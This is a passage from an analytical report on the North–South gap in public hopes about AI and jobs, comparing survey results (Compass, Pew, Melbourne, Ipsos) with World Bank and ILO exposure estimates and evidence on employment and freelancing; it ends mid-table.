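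An American survey shows how much the answer options can matter. For *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), Pew Research Center asked US adults in June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country, more jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years. They could also say they were not sure. Of the 3,488 respondents, 71 percent expected fewer jobs, 5 percent expected more, 10 percent expected little difference and 14 percent were unsure. Pew drew them from a panel that it recruits at random, so people could not sign up for it themselves.

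Someone who expects AI to make little difference to the number of jobs should logically reject the Compass statement that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. By that logic, 81 percent of Americans would have rejected it in June 2026, not counting those who were unsure. Because percentages depend so heavily on the answer options offered, comparing the gap between countries within one survey is safer than comparing percentages across surveys.

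The American figures support the Compass's finding that doubt in the North has grown. The share of US adults who expected fewer jobs from AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. The share who expected more jobs was 5 percent in both years, so the increase came from people who had been unsure or had expected little change.

A much larger Pew study by Lippert and colleagues, covering 37 countries, found that more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth. The Compass's global average shows the same pattern.

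In the Melbourne study, as in the Compass, people were less worried about AI the closer the question was to their own job. Half of employees expected AI to lead to job losses overall, and two in five thought it would replace jobs in their own area of work, but only 20 percent reported job insecurity linked to AI.

Young people in poorer countries often feel both hopeful and worried about what AI will do to their own prospects. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) reports on a survey by the charity Restless Development with researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. The survey covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in eight African countries, India and Nepal, and included the United Kingdom for comparison. Half of respondents expected AI to improve their employment and economic opportunities within five years. In each country, between 32 and 50 percent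 were concerned about its effect on their future income.

Young men in the United Kingdom felt more negative about AI and work than young men elsewhere, which fits the general divide. But two-thirds of the respondents used AI every day, so they were far from typical. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 14 percent of Kenyans and 20 percent of Nigerians under 35 had heard or read a lot about AI.

### What face-to-face interviews find

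That Pew survey is the best check on the online results. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports results from nationally representative samples in 25 countries. Pew, a non-partisan American research organisation funded mainly by a charitable trust, interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and 5,023 Americans that June. It interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones.

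Pew first described AI as technology designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. It then asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The survey had no question about jobs, so it is relevant only to the first of the three questions, whether AI is good on the whole.

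The survey covered 12 of the Compass's 13 Northern countries, all except New Zealand. It also covered nine of the 19 Southern ones: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. All nine had face-to-face interviews. Averaging Pew's figures with each country counting equally, as the Compass does, gives these percentages:

| Answer (Pew, 2025) | 12 Northern countries | 9 Southern countries |
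|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 15 | 16 |
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 32 |
| Equally excited and concerned | 46 | 41 |
| No answer | 2 | 12 |
| Had heard nothing at all about AI | 10 | 34 |

People in the South were no more excited about AI than people in the North. They were about six points less likely to be mainly concerned, but much of that difference comes from people who gave no answer. Among those who answered, 38 percent were mainly concerned in the average Northern country and 35 percent in the average Southern one.

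This is very different from the Compass, where Southern respondents were 24 points more likely to say that AI had improved their everyday lives. Who took part probably explains some of the difference. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI, and that people with less education tend to be more concerned. In poorer countries, online panels include too many people who are constantly online and too few with less education.

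The form of the question may also matter. Pew's respondents chose between excitement and concern, so a general habit of agreeing with statements cannot make Southern answers look more hopeful. Pew also asked about feelings, whereas the Compass asked about effects that people had noticed in their own lives. A person can find a translation app useful and still feel uneasy about where AI is going. The Pew result therefore does not prove that the Compass's 24 points are an error, but it makes it hard to describe the whole Southern public as enthusiastic about AI.

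Pew left out ten of the 19 Southern countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which may well be more enthusiastic than the nine it covered. Adding the missing countries could widen the gap, but hardly to the 24 points the Compass found. For excitement across all 19 to be that far above the Northern average, about 60 percent of people in the missing ten would have to be mainly excited. The highest figure Pew found anywhere was 29 percent, in Israel.

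A more serious weakness of the Pew figures is that many people gave an opinion on something they had only just learned about. In Kenya, 49 percent had heard nothing at all about AI, but only 10 percent did not say how it made them feel. At least 39 percent of Kenyan adults therefore expressed a feeling about AI without having heard of it before the interview. The minimum was 38 percent in Indonesia and 25 percent in Brazil.

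These answers could understate enthusiasm among people who know about AI. Suppose that none of the people who had heard nothing about AI were mainly excited by it. Excited respondents would then make up about 24 percent of everyone else in the South and 17 percent in the North. Even on this generous assumption, the gap is only about seven points.

Awareness of AI closely follows national income. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between income per head and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. That share ranged from 53 percent in Japan to 12 percent in Kenya.

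A separate South African survey supports the awareness figures. According to The Media Online (2025), it had over 3,000 respondents and aimed to represent the whole country. The University of Cape Town's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) reports that 37 percent had never heard of AI and another 36 percent had heard of it but knew very little. Pew found that 34 percent of South Africans had heard nothing about AI, while another 6 percent gave no answer.

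Awareness this low is hard to reconcile with some of the Compass's country results. In 2025, 86 percent of its Kenyan respondents said AI had had a positive impact on their everyday lives. If 86 percent of all Kenyan adults believed this and 49 percent had never heard of AI, at least 35 percent (86 + 49 − 100) would have to credit AI with improving their lives without having heard of it. Awareness may have grown between the two surveys, but surely not from about half of adults to nearly all. The Compass's Kenyan respondents must be much better connected than Kenyans in general.

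Afrobarometer, which has surveyed African countries since 1999, would be well placed to ask this wider public about jobs because it interviews random samples of adults face to face in the language they choose. Its *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) draws on 53,444 interviews in 39 countries, where on average only 18 percent of people owned a computer. Afrobarometer began a new round of surveys in July 2026, but AI is not among the new themes it announced.

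### Countries that break the pattern

People who were mainly excited about AI outnumbered those who were mainly concerned in only two of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, Israel and South Korea, both of which are rich. The shares were 29 and 21 percent in Israel, and 22 and 16 percent in South Korea. Among Israelis, 46 percent of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15 percent of those aged 50 and over.

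South Korea also shows that answers to one question can be a poor guide to answers to another. Its 16 percent was the lowest level of concern in the Pew survey, but in the 2025 Compass South Koreans were the most worried about their own jobs, at 58 percent. The surveys used different samples, but a difference this large probably reflects the questions too. South Koreans may be relaxed about AI in daily life and still expect it to do their work.

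Gillespie and colleagues list Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia as further exceptions among the advanced economies, with comparatively high trust in AI and positive attitudes to it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that over 80 percent of respondents in each of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. People who expect profound change may not welcome it, but Singapore's results in both sources suggest that region can matter as much as income.

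Brazil is the clearest exception in the South. Pew found 48 percent of Brazilians mainly concerned about AI and 10 percent mainly excited, almost the same as the American figures of 50 and 10. In Argentina, 39 percent were mainly concerned, which was also above the Northern average. These results conflict with the excitement Ipsos found in Latin America, and with Brazil's place among the four most positive countries in the Public First poll.

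The Melbourne study has evidence for both views of Brazil. The share of Brazilians who felt worried about AI rose from half in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, and the share who thought its benefits outweigh its risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. But 44 percent is still above Australia's 30 percent, the lowest of any country according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

Survey results for Indonesia differ widely. Stanford HAI counts it among the world's most optimistic countries, and in the 2025 Compass its respondents were the least worried about their own jobs. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, 32 percent of Indonesians were mainly concerned and 14 percent mainly excited, while 43 percent had heard nothing about AI. Educated people in Jakarta may well be as hopeful as the online surveys suggest, but many other Indonesians had no opinion about AI.

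### The direction and size of the divide

The measured gaps fall into two clusters, depending more on how the pollster found and questioned people than on whether the subject was jobs:

| Survey and question | North or advanced (%) | South or emerging (%) | How much more hopeful the South is (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass 2026, online: doubt that AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys | 70 | 43 | 27 |
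| People Matters, on the Melbourne study, online: AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | 23 | 39 | 16 |
| Gillespie and colleagues, online: accept the use of AI | 65 | 84 | 19 |
| Gillespie and colleagues, online: trust AI systems | 39 | 57 | 18 |
| Poushter and colleagues, face to face in the South: mainly concerned about AI | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Poushter and colleagues, face to face in the South: mainly excited about AI | 15 | 16 | 0 |

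The direction of the divide is well established among people who answer online surveys. Two separate research teams found it using nearly the same question about jobs. A reasonable estimate of the gap among these respondents is 15 to 25 points, and the Compass result is at the high end of that range. The divide is probably smaller in whole populations, but Pew's 2025 figures measure general feelings about AI, not views on jobs, so they don't show how large the divide on jobs is.

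Counting people who have never heard of AI as having no view would also make the North and South differ more in doubt than in hope. If the Compass's 2026 percentages held for everyone else, then by Pew's 2025 awareness figures about 38 percent of Southern adults would be hopeful about jobs, 28 percent doubtful and 34 percent without an opinion. In the North, 27 percent would be hopeful, 63 percent doubtful and 10 percent without an opinion.

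On those assumptions, hope would be only 11 points higher in the South than in the North, while doubt would be 35 points lower. Awareness has probably grown since early 2025, which would bring the numbers closer to the Compass's own. Even so, much of the South's apparent optimism in the headline may be the absence of the firm doubts now common in the North.

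## The view that the gap reflects different prospects for work

People in the Global South and the Global North may each be right about their own economies. Generative AI is best at office work, which employs a much larger share of people in Germany than in Kenya. A German who expects AI to destroy good jobs and a Kenyan who expects it to create them may both be judging their own country's prospects sensibly.

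The figures that best support this view come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could also meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer countries and 18.7 percent in the richer ones, according to a World Bank press release (2026). For every job at risk of automation, then, AI could make about 3.6 jobs more productive in poorer countries (16.2 ÷ 4.5), but only 1.3 in richer ones (18.7 ÷ 14.2). These income groups closely match the Compass's 2025 groups, except for Saudi Arabia.

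AI may also be more useful where expert help is scarce. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. A shopkeeper who could not afford an accountant or a marketing adviser can now ask a chatbot. In a World Bank survey of registered firms with 5 to 19 workers, 17 percent in six developing countries had recently used a chatbot, not far below the 24 percent in the United States.

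Some Southern countries also make the equipment that AI runs on. China, Mexico and Vietnam, all in the 2025 Compass, were among the five developing countries that exported the most AI-related goods in 2025. People there can see new factory work that doesn't depend on what chatbots can do.

People in the Global North have their own reasons for doubt. A larger share of their jobs is at risk, and they may also suspect that the profits from AI will go to shareholders. In the European Union, workers' share of income has tended to fall in regions with more AI patents.

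### How researchers estimate exposure

The World Bank's figures measure exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks AI could do or assist with. They are based on an index from a Polish research institute and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the index was built.

The researchers began with Poland's official list of occupations, which divides about 2,500 jobs into 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 people working in Poland how far AI could automate a sample of tasks from their own broad type of work, and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks. Polish and international experts reviewed the ratings over several rounds and adjusted some. The researchers then gave the results to an AI model, which scored the remaining tasks and those in the ILO's international list of 436 occupations.

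An occupation's place in the index depends on the average of its task scores and how much they vary. In an invented example, a data-entry clerk and an office manager each have four tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The clerk's tasks score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.07. AI could do nearly everything the clerk does. The manager's tasks score 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The scores vary more because AI could do some of the manager's tasks, such as writing reports, but not others, such as settling a quarrel between colleagues.

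The index would class the clerk's job as open to automation and the manager's as one where AI is more likely to help. The last step is to count workers. If 12 in every 100 workers in one country have jobs like the clerk's, and 3 in every 100 do in another, the countries' automation figures are 12 and 3 percent. An occupation gets the same score in every country, so the figures differ only because the countries have different mixes of jobs.

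In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) applied the index to 135 countries. Where a country had no detailed job statistics, they used exposure scores from a similar country. The 135 countries don't include China, and they account for only 31 percent of employment in upper-middle-income countries.

The ILO index covers generative AI as of about early 2025, meaning systems that write text and code, recognise images, produce audio and video, and connect to other software. It leaves out factory robots and older forms of machine learning. The scores reflect what people thought was technically possible. They don't account for whether an employer can afford or wants the tool, or for new jobs that AI might create.

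Other teams' exposure measures mostly agree with this one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.83 with those from a well-known American index that used human raters. This agreement is reassuring, but the raters could all be wrong about AI in the same way.

Assuming that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere probably understates the difference in exposure to AI between rich and poor countries. In surveys of workers' skills in 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in poorer countries do less analytical work and more manual work than people with the same job title in rich ones. When they adjusted for this, estimated exposure fell in Ghana and rose in Japan relative to other countries. This strengthens the case that the two publics face different risks.

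China could be a large exception. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) rated tasks separately for each of 124 countries and counted other kinds of automation as well as AI. Exposure ranged from 3.3 percent of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. Yet Chinese respondents were among the most positive about AI in everyday life in the 2025 Compass. If they are also hopeful about jobs, low exposure to automation can't be the reason.

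### Whether AI agents have made the estimates out of date

AI agents, which work through a series of steps on their own, can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The people who rated tasks for the ILO index had mostly seen chatbots that answered one request at a time. An agent that can plan a project, write the code and test it threatens jobs that seemed safe because they combined many different tasks.

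AI may therefore be able to automate some of the jobs that the World Bank expects it to assist. This table shows what would happen if the same proportion of these jobs were reclassified as automatable in both groups of countries. The proportions are illustrative.

| Assisted jobs that become automatable | High-income countries: jobs at risk (%) | Low- and middle-income countries: jobs at risk (%) | Difference (points) |
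|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| A quarter | 18.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Half | 23.6 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| All | 32.9 | 20.7 | 12.2 |

Rich countries still have a larger share of jobs at risk in every row, and the difference grows slightly. But if half of the assisted jobs move into the at-risk group, the share in poorer countries nearly triples, so the 4.5 percent figure would no longer be very reassuring.

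The proportions would probably differ. In poorer countries, many of the assisted jobs belong to drivers and shop assistants, whom a software agent can't easily replace, while in rich countries more of them belong to managers and technicians. Businesses in rich countries are also adopting agents faster. In the World Bank survey, 24 percent of American firms used agents or automated workflows, compared with 10 percent in the six developing countries. The published percentages are probably too low for both groups by now, but rich countries very likely still have more jobs at risk.

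Capable robots would leave more manual jobs exposed to AI. In a World Bank scenario where AI spreads to routine manual work, the exposed share of employment in low- and middle-income countries passes 50 percent by 2035, compared with 25 percent in the more moderate scenario. So if people in the Global South are hopeful because they think farm and factory work is safe from AI, their hope depends on slow progress in robotics.

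### What a quality job means where much work is informal

The Compass doesn't define a "quality job", and the phrase may mean different things in Lagos and Stockholm. The ILO uses a set of indicators for job quality rather than a single score. They include earnings, working hours, safety, job security, social insurance and workers' ability to organise.

In poorer countries, one of the ILO's most useful measures is informal employment, which is work that labour law, income tax and social insurance don't cover, either on paper or in practice. Employees normally count as informal if their employer pays nothing towards a pension and gives no paid leave or sick pay. Street traders with unregistered businesses also count. The ILO also tracks people who work for themselves without employees, or unpaid in a family business, since they rarely have a steady income or any protection if it stops.

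Someone who sells phone credit at a roadside may call any job with a regular wage a quality job, while a Swedish office worker may expect one to come with a permanent contract, a pension and parental leave. By the lower standard, AI is much more likely to create more quality jobs than it destroys, even if it has the same effect on both labour markets.

Many of the likely gains from AI in the South would not create quality jobs by the ILO's measures. If a chatbot helps a trader manage stock and earn 20 percent more, the trader is better off but still has no pension or sick pay, and nobody has a new job. A respondent could reasonably count this as AI improving work, but the Compass statement is about creating jobs.

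Some of the work AI creates is of poor quality. In 2023, Kenyan gig workers who labelled data for training AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the country's minimum wage was about $1.20. Fewer people would call these quality jobs than would count them as jobs at all.

Gmyrek and colleagues found that office occupations, which face the greatest threat from automation, make up a disproportionate share of good skilled jobs in poorer countries. In rich countries, clerical work once gave many women and young people a way into stable employment. Poorer countries may never develop as many clerical jobs if AI does the work first, which the researchers call a "white-collar bypass". Automating 4.5 percent of jobs could also remove a much larger share of the good ones. For example, if 15 percent of a country's jobs were good and all the automated jobs were among them, the country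 would lose 30 percent of its good jobs (4.5 ÷ 15).

### Sachs's argument about cheap labour

The FII Institute's report, written by Jeffrey Sachs, gives its own account of how AI could help poorer countries. For decades, many countries grew by using low wages to attract factories. Sachs argues that AI moves growth away from this model, towards higher productivity, better-educated workers and services.

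In the FII Institute (2026) summary, output and employment grow in different sectors. AI raises output in farming, mining, green energy and modern services, where growth may depend more on capital than on extra workers. Most new jobs come from construction, health care, education, tourism and public administration. Sachs also expects film, music, fashion and design to provide jobs and exports, because these industries need many workers and can sell abroad.

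For this to work, money has to move from the first set of industries to the second. If AI makes a copper mine more profitable, the country gains few mining jobs. It gains teaching and nursing jobs if the government taxes the mine and spends the money on schools and clinics, or if people with higher incomes buy more services. Sachs accepts that AI won't guarantee shared growth by itself, and he considers education the investment with the highest return.

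This is a coherent reason for hope, but it depends heavily on governments. Most Southern respondents in the 2025 Compass were unhappy about corruption in their country, so many may doubt that their government would spend the money well. The argument is also bad news for countries that still depend on cheap labour. Workers in an Indonesian garment factory, for example, don't benefit from the end of the low-wage model unless other jobs are available to them.

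AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* makes the pessimistic case that poorer countries could lose both of their main routes to growth if AI automates digital services and expensive machines take over more factory work. Kenya, for example, is launching a policy to bring in a million outsourcing jobs over five years, as AI is becoming able to do that kind of work.

### Why low exposure also limits the gains

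A farmer whose work AI can't do may also have little use for AI. If present patterns continue, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. About two-thirds of this difference comes from slower adoption in developing countries and one-third from lower exposure to AI.

The estimates for economic growth do not fit well with the view that better prospects explain Southern hope. In the most optimistic scenario, AI adds 2.4 percentage points to annual potential growth in advanced economies in the 2020s, raising it from 1.2 to 3.6 percent, but only 0.8 points in developing ones, raising it from 4.1 to 4.9 percent. If people based their answers on how much AI would help their economy, the North should be more hopeful. Northern doubt makes more sense if people expect the growth to bring profits and not jobs.

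Many workers who could benefit from AI can't get online. In the countries where they could estimate internet access, Gmyrek and colleagues counted 441.8 million jobs that AI could assist. The workers in 66.9 million of those jobs had no connection. Internet access is much lower in the poorest countries. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have it, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau. In Latin America, poor digital access limits the gains in up to half of the jobs that AI could make more productive, or about 17 million, according to the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*.

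Most of the workers whom AI could replace work in offices that are already online, so a lack of internet access protects few of them. In low-income countries, 72 percent of the graduates whose jobs AI could automate have internet access. These countries could therefore lose jobs to AI before they benefit from it.

Electricity and schooling are obstacles too. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024, and 89 percent of ten-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text. By April 2025, about a quarter of internet users in rich countries used ChatGPT. In lower-middle-income countries the share was 4.7 percent, and in the poorest countries it was only 0.7 percent.

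Access to AI as a cheap expert doesn't guarantee that every shopkeeper will benefit, either. In a Kenyan study, small business owners received advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but weaker ones did worse than before, partly because their owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit them.

### Whether the risk to people's own jobs fits their answers

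If people judged AI by the threat to their own work, the difference in exposure would explain only a small part of the gap. Suppose that everyone whose job AI could automate doubts the Compass statement, and that everyone else doubts it at the same rate *d* in both groups. To get the South's 43 percent, *d* has to be

(0.43 − 0.045) ÷ (1 − 0.045) = 0.403.

Doubt in the North would then be

0.142 + (1 − 0.142) × 0.403 = 0.488,

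or 49 percent. The predicted gap is 6 points, and the real one is 27. The 2025 Compass also found a gap of 6 points when it asked about people's own jobs. The match is partly luck, but both figures suggest that personal risk is a minor part of the story. For different prospects to explain the rest, people would have to be judging their whole country's economy, or their children's chances in it.

The makeup of the survey's samples weakens the explanation further. The World Bank's 4.5 percent is an average across all workers, including farmers and street traders, but many of the Compass's Southern samples lean towards urban, educated people, who are more likely to work in offices. In low-income countries, generative AI could automate the jobs of 13.2 percent of college graduates, close to the 14.2 percent for all workers in rich countries. Southern respondents may therefore face risks similar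 to those of Northern respondents, yet they are much more hopeful.

Differences by age don't fit this view well either. In upper-middle-income countries, AI could automate the jobs of about 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 and 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. Young people nonetheless gave more hopeful answers than older people in the 2025 Compass. Safer jobs don't explain their hope, but they may expect to adapt more easily or simply like the technology more.

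The most hopeful region in 2026 was the Middle East and North Africa, where two of the three countries surveyed in 2025 were Egypt and Morocco. The World Bank names both among the places where job losses from AI could do substantial harm, because they have positioned themselves as exporters of services and the region already has many unemployed graduates. In Egypt, though, the bank also expects AI to assist more export-related jobs than it replaces. Still, nobody looking only at these prospects would have predicted that the region would be the most hopeful.

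### What has happened to employment so far

The best-known evidence supporting Northern doubt concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Gmyrek and colleagues report that it found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed workers. The result held after the researchers allowed for firm-wide changes, such as a general hiring freeze. Employers mainly cut jobs rather than wages.

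This is serious for those workers but small for the economy as a whole. If they made up 2 percent of all employment, for example, a 13 percent fall would remove about 0.3 percent of jobs. The study also compares groups, so it can't show whether AI created jobs elsewhere. The World Bank judges from the wider research that the overall effect on labour demand in advanced economies is still unclear.

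The World Bank describes a study by Huang and colleagues of online job advertisements in 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for jobs that AI could easily replace fell substantially in high-income countries. In the others, the fall was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the most direct support for the view that the two publics face different conditions, but it is limited because many jobs in poorer countries are never advertised online.

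Job prospects are worse in some parts of the South. In South Asia, monthly job advertisements fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest to replace with it. Hiring slowed more at multinational companies than at local firms. A Chinese study of job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 also found losses, especially in entry-level and well-paid jobs and for highly educated workers. Young graduates in Shanghai and Boston may have job prospects more like each other's than like a farmer's.

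AI threatens poorer countries most directly in outsourced office work. According to *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026), this work employs more than 4 million people in India and 1.3 million in the Philippines, where it produces 7 to 11 percent of national income. The Indian jobs make up less than 1 percent of the country's workforce, but they are the kind ambitious families hope for. The Philippines was not in the 2025 Compass, so its workers' worries could not have affected that year's Southern average.

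Betai and Chen studied a large online marketplace where clients, mostly in rich countries, hire freelancers, mostly in poorer ones. Their data cover more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024. To measure each skill's exposure to AI, they asked an AI model 100 times how well AI could perform it and averaged the answers. They then checked whether demand fell further for the more exposed skills than for the less exposed ones after ChatGPT appeared. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect all skills equally, such as a slowdown in the world economy.

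For a skill with average exposure, contracts fell by 34 percent and their total value by 43 percent. These losses were concentrated in developing countries, and the researchers found no effect in developed ones. One of their slides puts the fall in value at 53 percent, but that looks like the same estimate in logarithms. The World Bank mentions a 39 percent fall "in 2025", which appears to come from an earlier version of this study, but the study's data end in 2024.

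The 34 percent is a comparison with an imaginary skill that AI can't perform at all. Comparing two real skills is more informative. The AI model rated writing at about 9.1 out of 10 and genealogy at 3.1. With Betai and Chen's estimate, contracts for writing fell relative to contracts for genealogy by

1 − exp(−0.608 × 0.6) = 0.31,

or about 31 percent.

The freelancers who kept working had 37 percent fewer jobs each, but the average contract was worth 41 percent more. Their earnings were therefore about 89 percent of what they would have been (0.63 × 1.41), a drop small enough to be due to chance. The number of active workers fell by 35 percent, and nobody knows what those who stopped are doing now. The top 1 percent of freelancers also took a larger share of the work.

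Other research is more encouraging. Cao and Li found that fluent non-native English speakers on Upwork, another freelancing site, won more clients in high-income countries after ChatGPT arrived, according to the National University of Singapore article *Levelling the playing field*. AI had apparently removed some of the advantage of being a native speaker. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) hopes that AI and remote work will let large numbers of people earn rich-country incomes without leaving home. Studies of outsourcing as a whole have mixed results, and some find no measurable effect.

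There is less evidence of new jobs in the South than in the North. In the first half of 2025, job advertisements in rich countries were over five times as likely to list AI skills as those in middle-income countries. Jobs in the sectors most exposed to AI grew as a share of employment in poorer countries between 2012 and 2023, but most of that growth came before ChatGPT's release.

The employment evidence gives some support to Northern doubts, since AI does seem to be making it harder for young people to start certain careers. But it doesn't show that AI is destroying more jobs than it creates across rich economies. The research gives most people in the South less reason to fear AI than people in the North have, though it doesn't yet give them much reason to expect many new quality jobs. It does give freelancers and outsourced office workers in the South reason to worry.

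### Reasonable expectations and correct ones

The gap can be reasonable even if one or both publics turn out to be wrong, because people can draw sensible conclusions from different evidence. If a woman in Toronto sees graduates struggling to find their first job, and a man in Accra sees a neighbour's shop doing better with an AI assistant, it makes sense for her to be more doubtful than he is. Neither has seen enough to know how many jobs AI will create over the next ten years.

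Both majorities could be right, but only if people answered about their own countries. AI could create more quality jobs than it destroys in Ghana and fewer than it destroys in Canada. If people answered about the whole world, most respondents in one of the two groups are wrong.

Current evidence justifies some difference in doubt between North and South. A 27-point gap is harder to justify, because Southerners who answer online surveys often have the most exposed jobs. Their hope may also last longer than the facts support, because jobs that are never created are much harder to see than layoffs. People notice when an American company dismisses its junior programmers, but nobody loses an existing job if AI keeps an outsourcing centre in Nairobi from opening.

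## The view that the gap reflects general outlook and experience of AI

Hardly anyone knows how many jobs AI will create, so people asked to agree or disagree may answer based on a general feeling about where the world is heading, or on whether AI has been useful to them so far. If most people answer this way, people in the South are more hopeful about AI and jobs because they are more hopeful about the future in general, and job prospects explain little of the difference.

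### Hope about much more than AI

The 2025 Compass gives this view a good deal of support. The gap on jobs was about as large as the gaps on several subjects that have nothing to do with AI:

| Percentage who were hopeful (2025) | Global South | Global North | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is going in the right direction | 50 | 19 | 31 |
| The future of the global economy | 52 | 22 | 30 |
| Technology improving living conditions | 65 | 39 | 26 |
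| Their own future | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| Their country is going in the right direction | 58 | 35 | 23 |
| AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys | 58 | 35 | 23 |
| Green jobs will replace those lost in fossil fuels | 75 | 53 | 22 |
| Their own life is going in the right direction | 78 | 73 | 5 |

The result on green jobs is the most useful, because respondents again had to weigh new jobs against lost ones. The gap between South and North was 22 points for green jobs and 23 for AI. Southerners were 17 points less hopeful about AI than about green energy, and Northerners were 18 points less hopeful. If Northerners were doubtful mainly because AI threatens more of their jobs, the gap should have been clearly wider for AI.

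The two gaps could have different causes. China, for example, makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so its respondents have good reason to expect green jobs. A tendency to agree with survey statements would also raise both Southern figures. The close match may be partly chance, since there is only one such pair of questions.

The gaps also tend to shrink when people judge their own situation. On whether things are going in the right direction, the gap was 31 points for the world, 23 for the country and 5 for people's own lives. The pattern was similar for AI, with a gap of 23 points on jobs in general and 6 on people's own jobs.

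People's own future seems to be an exception, with a gap of 24 points, but respondents to that question could be neither optimistic nor pessimistic. About 35 percent of Northerners and 20 percent of Southerners took neither side. Among the rest, 88 percent of Southerners (70 ÷ 80) and 71 percent of Northerners (46 ÷ 65) were optimistic. The resulting gap of 17 points is still much larger than 5 points, so the pattern is only rough.

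General outlook also explains better than job prospects which region was most hopeful about AI and jobs. In 2025, 75 percent of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa thought their countries were going in the right direction, compared with 61 percent in Asia, the next highest region, and 26 percent in Europe, the lowest. The National reported that the Middle East and North Africa was also the most hopeful region about AI and jobs in 2026. However, Africa was more optimistic than the Middle East about technology and people's own futures, so optimism about those subjects would not have predicted the 2026 result.

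The 2026 North–South results on general outlook are unconfirmed. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that 85 percent of Saudis thought their country was going in the right direction, a share exceeded only in Vietnam and China. The same three countries led in 2025. *Ipsos Global Trends 10th Edition* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that people were still optimistic for themselves, but many had become less optimistic about the world around them.

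Such a change in mood could explain the rise in Northern doubt about AI and jobs. The share of people across all 32 countries who expect life in their country to get better fell by two points between 2025 and 2026. If the whole fall happened in the 13 Northern countries, it was about five points there (2 × 32 ÷ 13), the same as the rise in doubt. But the fall may equally have happened in the South.

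### Why Southerners also see a threat

In 2025, Southerners were about as likely as Northerners to call AI tools a threat to society. If Southerners were simply more cheerful, they should have been less afraid of AI.

The usual reply is that people can expect both benefits and dangers from AI. A woman in Lagos, for example, may think AI will bring jobs to her city and also help criminals fake her voice. Ipsos found many people with such mixed feelings in 2026.

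Southern respondents were hopeful about where things were going but also quite worried about the present. In 2025, 48 percent named unemployment as one of their country's top three priorities, compared with 18 percent in the North. They were more likely to worry about affording energy (80 percent against 68 percent) and slightly more likely to expect to have too little money in retirement (62 percent against 58 percent).

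This reply also weakens the view, however. If people can distinguish AI's possible benefits from its possible harms, their answers reflect more than a general mood, and their answers about jobs probably reflect, in part, what they expect to happen to jobs. The view is more believable if it claims only that people in the Global South expect material progress and see technology as part of it, without thinking that technology is safe.

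Even the narrower form of this view is hard to reconcile with Pew's 2025 interviews, in which Southerners were no more excited about AI than Northerners. Pew's nine Southern countries included India and Nigeria, which were among the most optimistic in that year's Compass. Pew reached a wider public than the Compass did, but if a hopeful outlook were enough to make people enthusiastic about AI, Pew should still have found Southerners somewhat more excited.

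If attitudes to AI closely follow general outlook, the two should also change together over time. In the Compass, the share of people who thought their country was going in the right direction rose from 34 percent in 2024 to 48 percent in 2025, but Ipsos's yearly AI survey found that attitudes to AI had hardly changed since 2023. However, the Compass added eight countries in 2025, which may have caused much of the rise. In a separate Ipsos series, the share expecting a better global economy in the coming year was 46 percent in late 2022 and 49 percent in late 2025, so by that measure general outlook had barely changed either.

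### Links between countries and links between people

Countries that are optimistic in general may also be hopeful about AI without the optimists in them being any more hopeful than their neighbours. Researchers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the ecological fallacy. Take two invented countries with 100 respondents each:

| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
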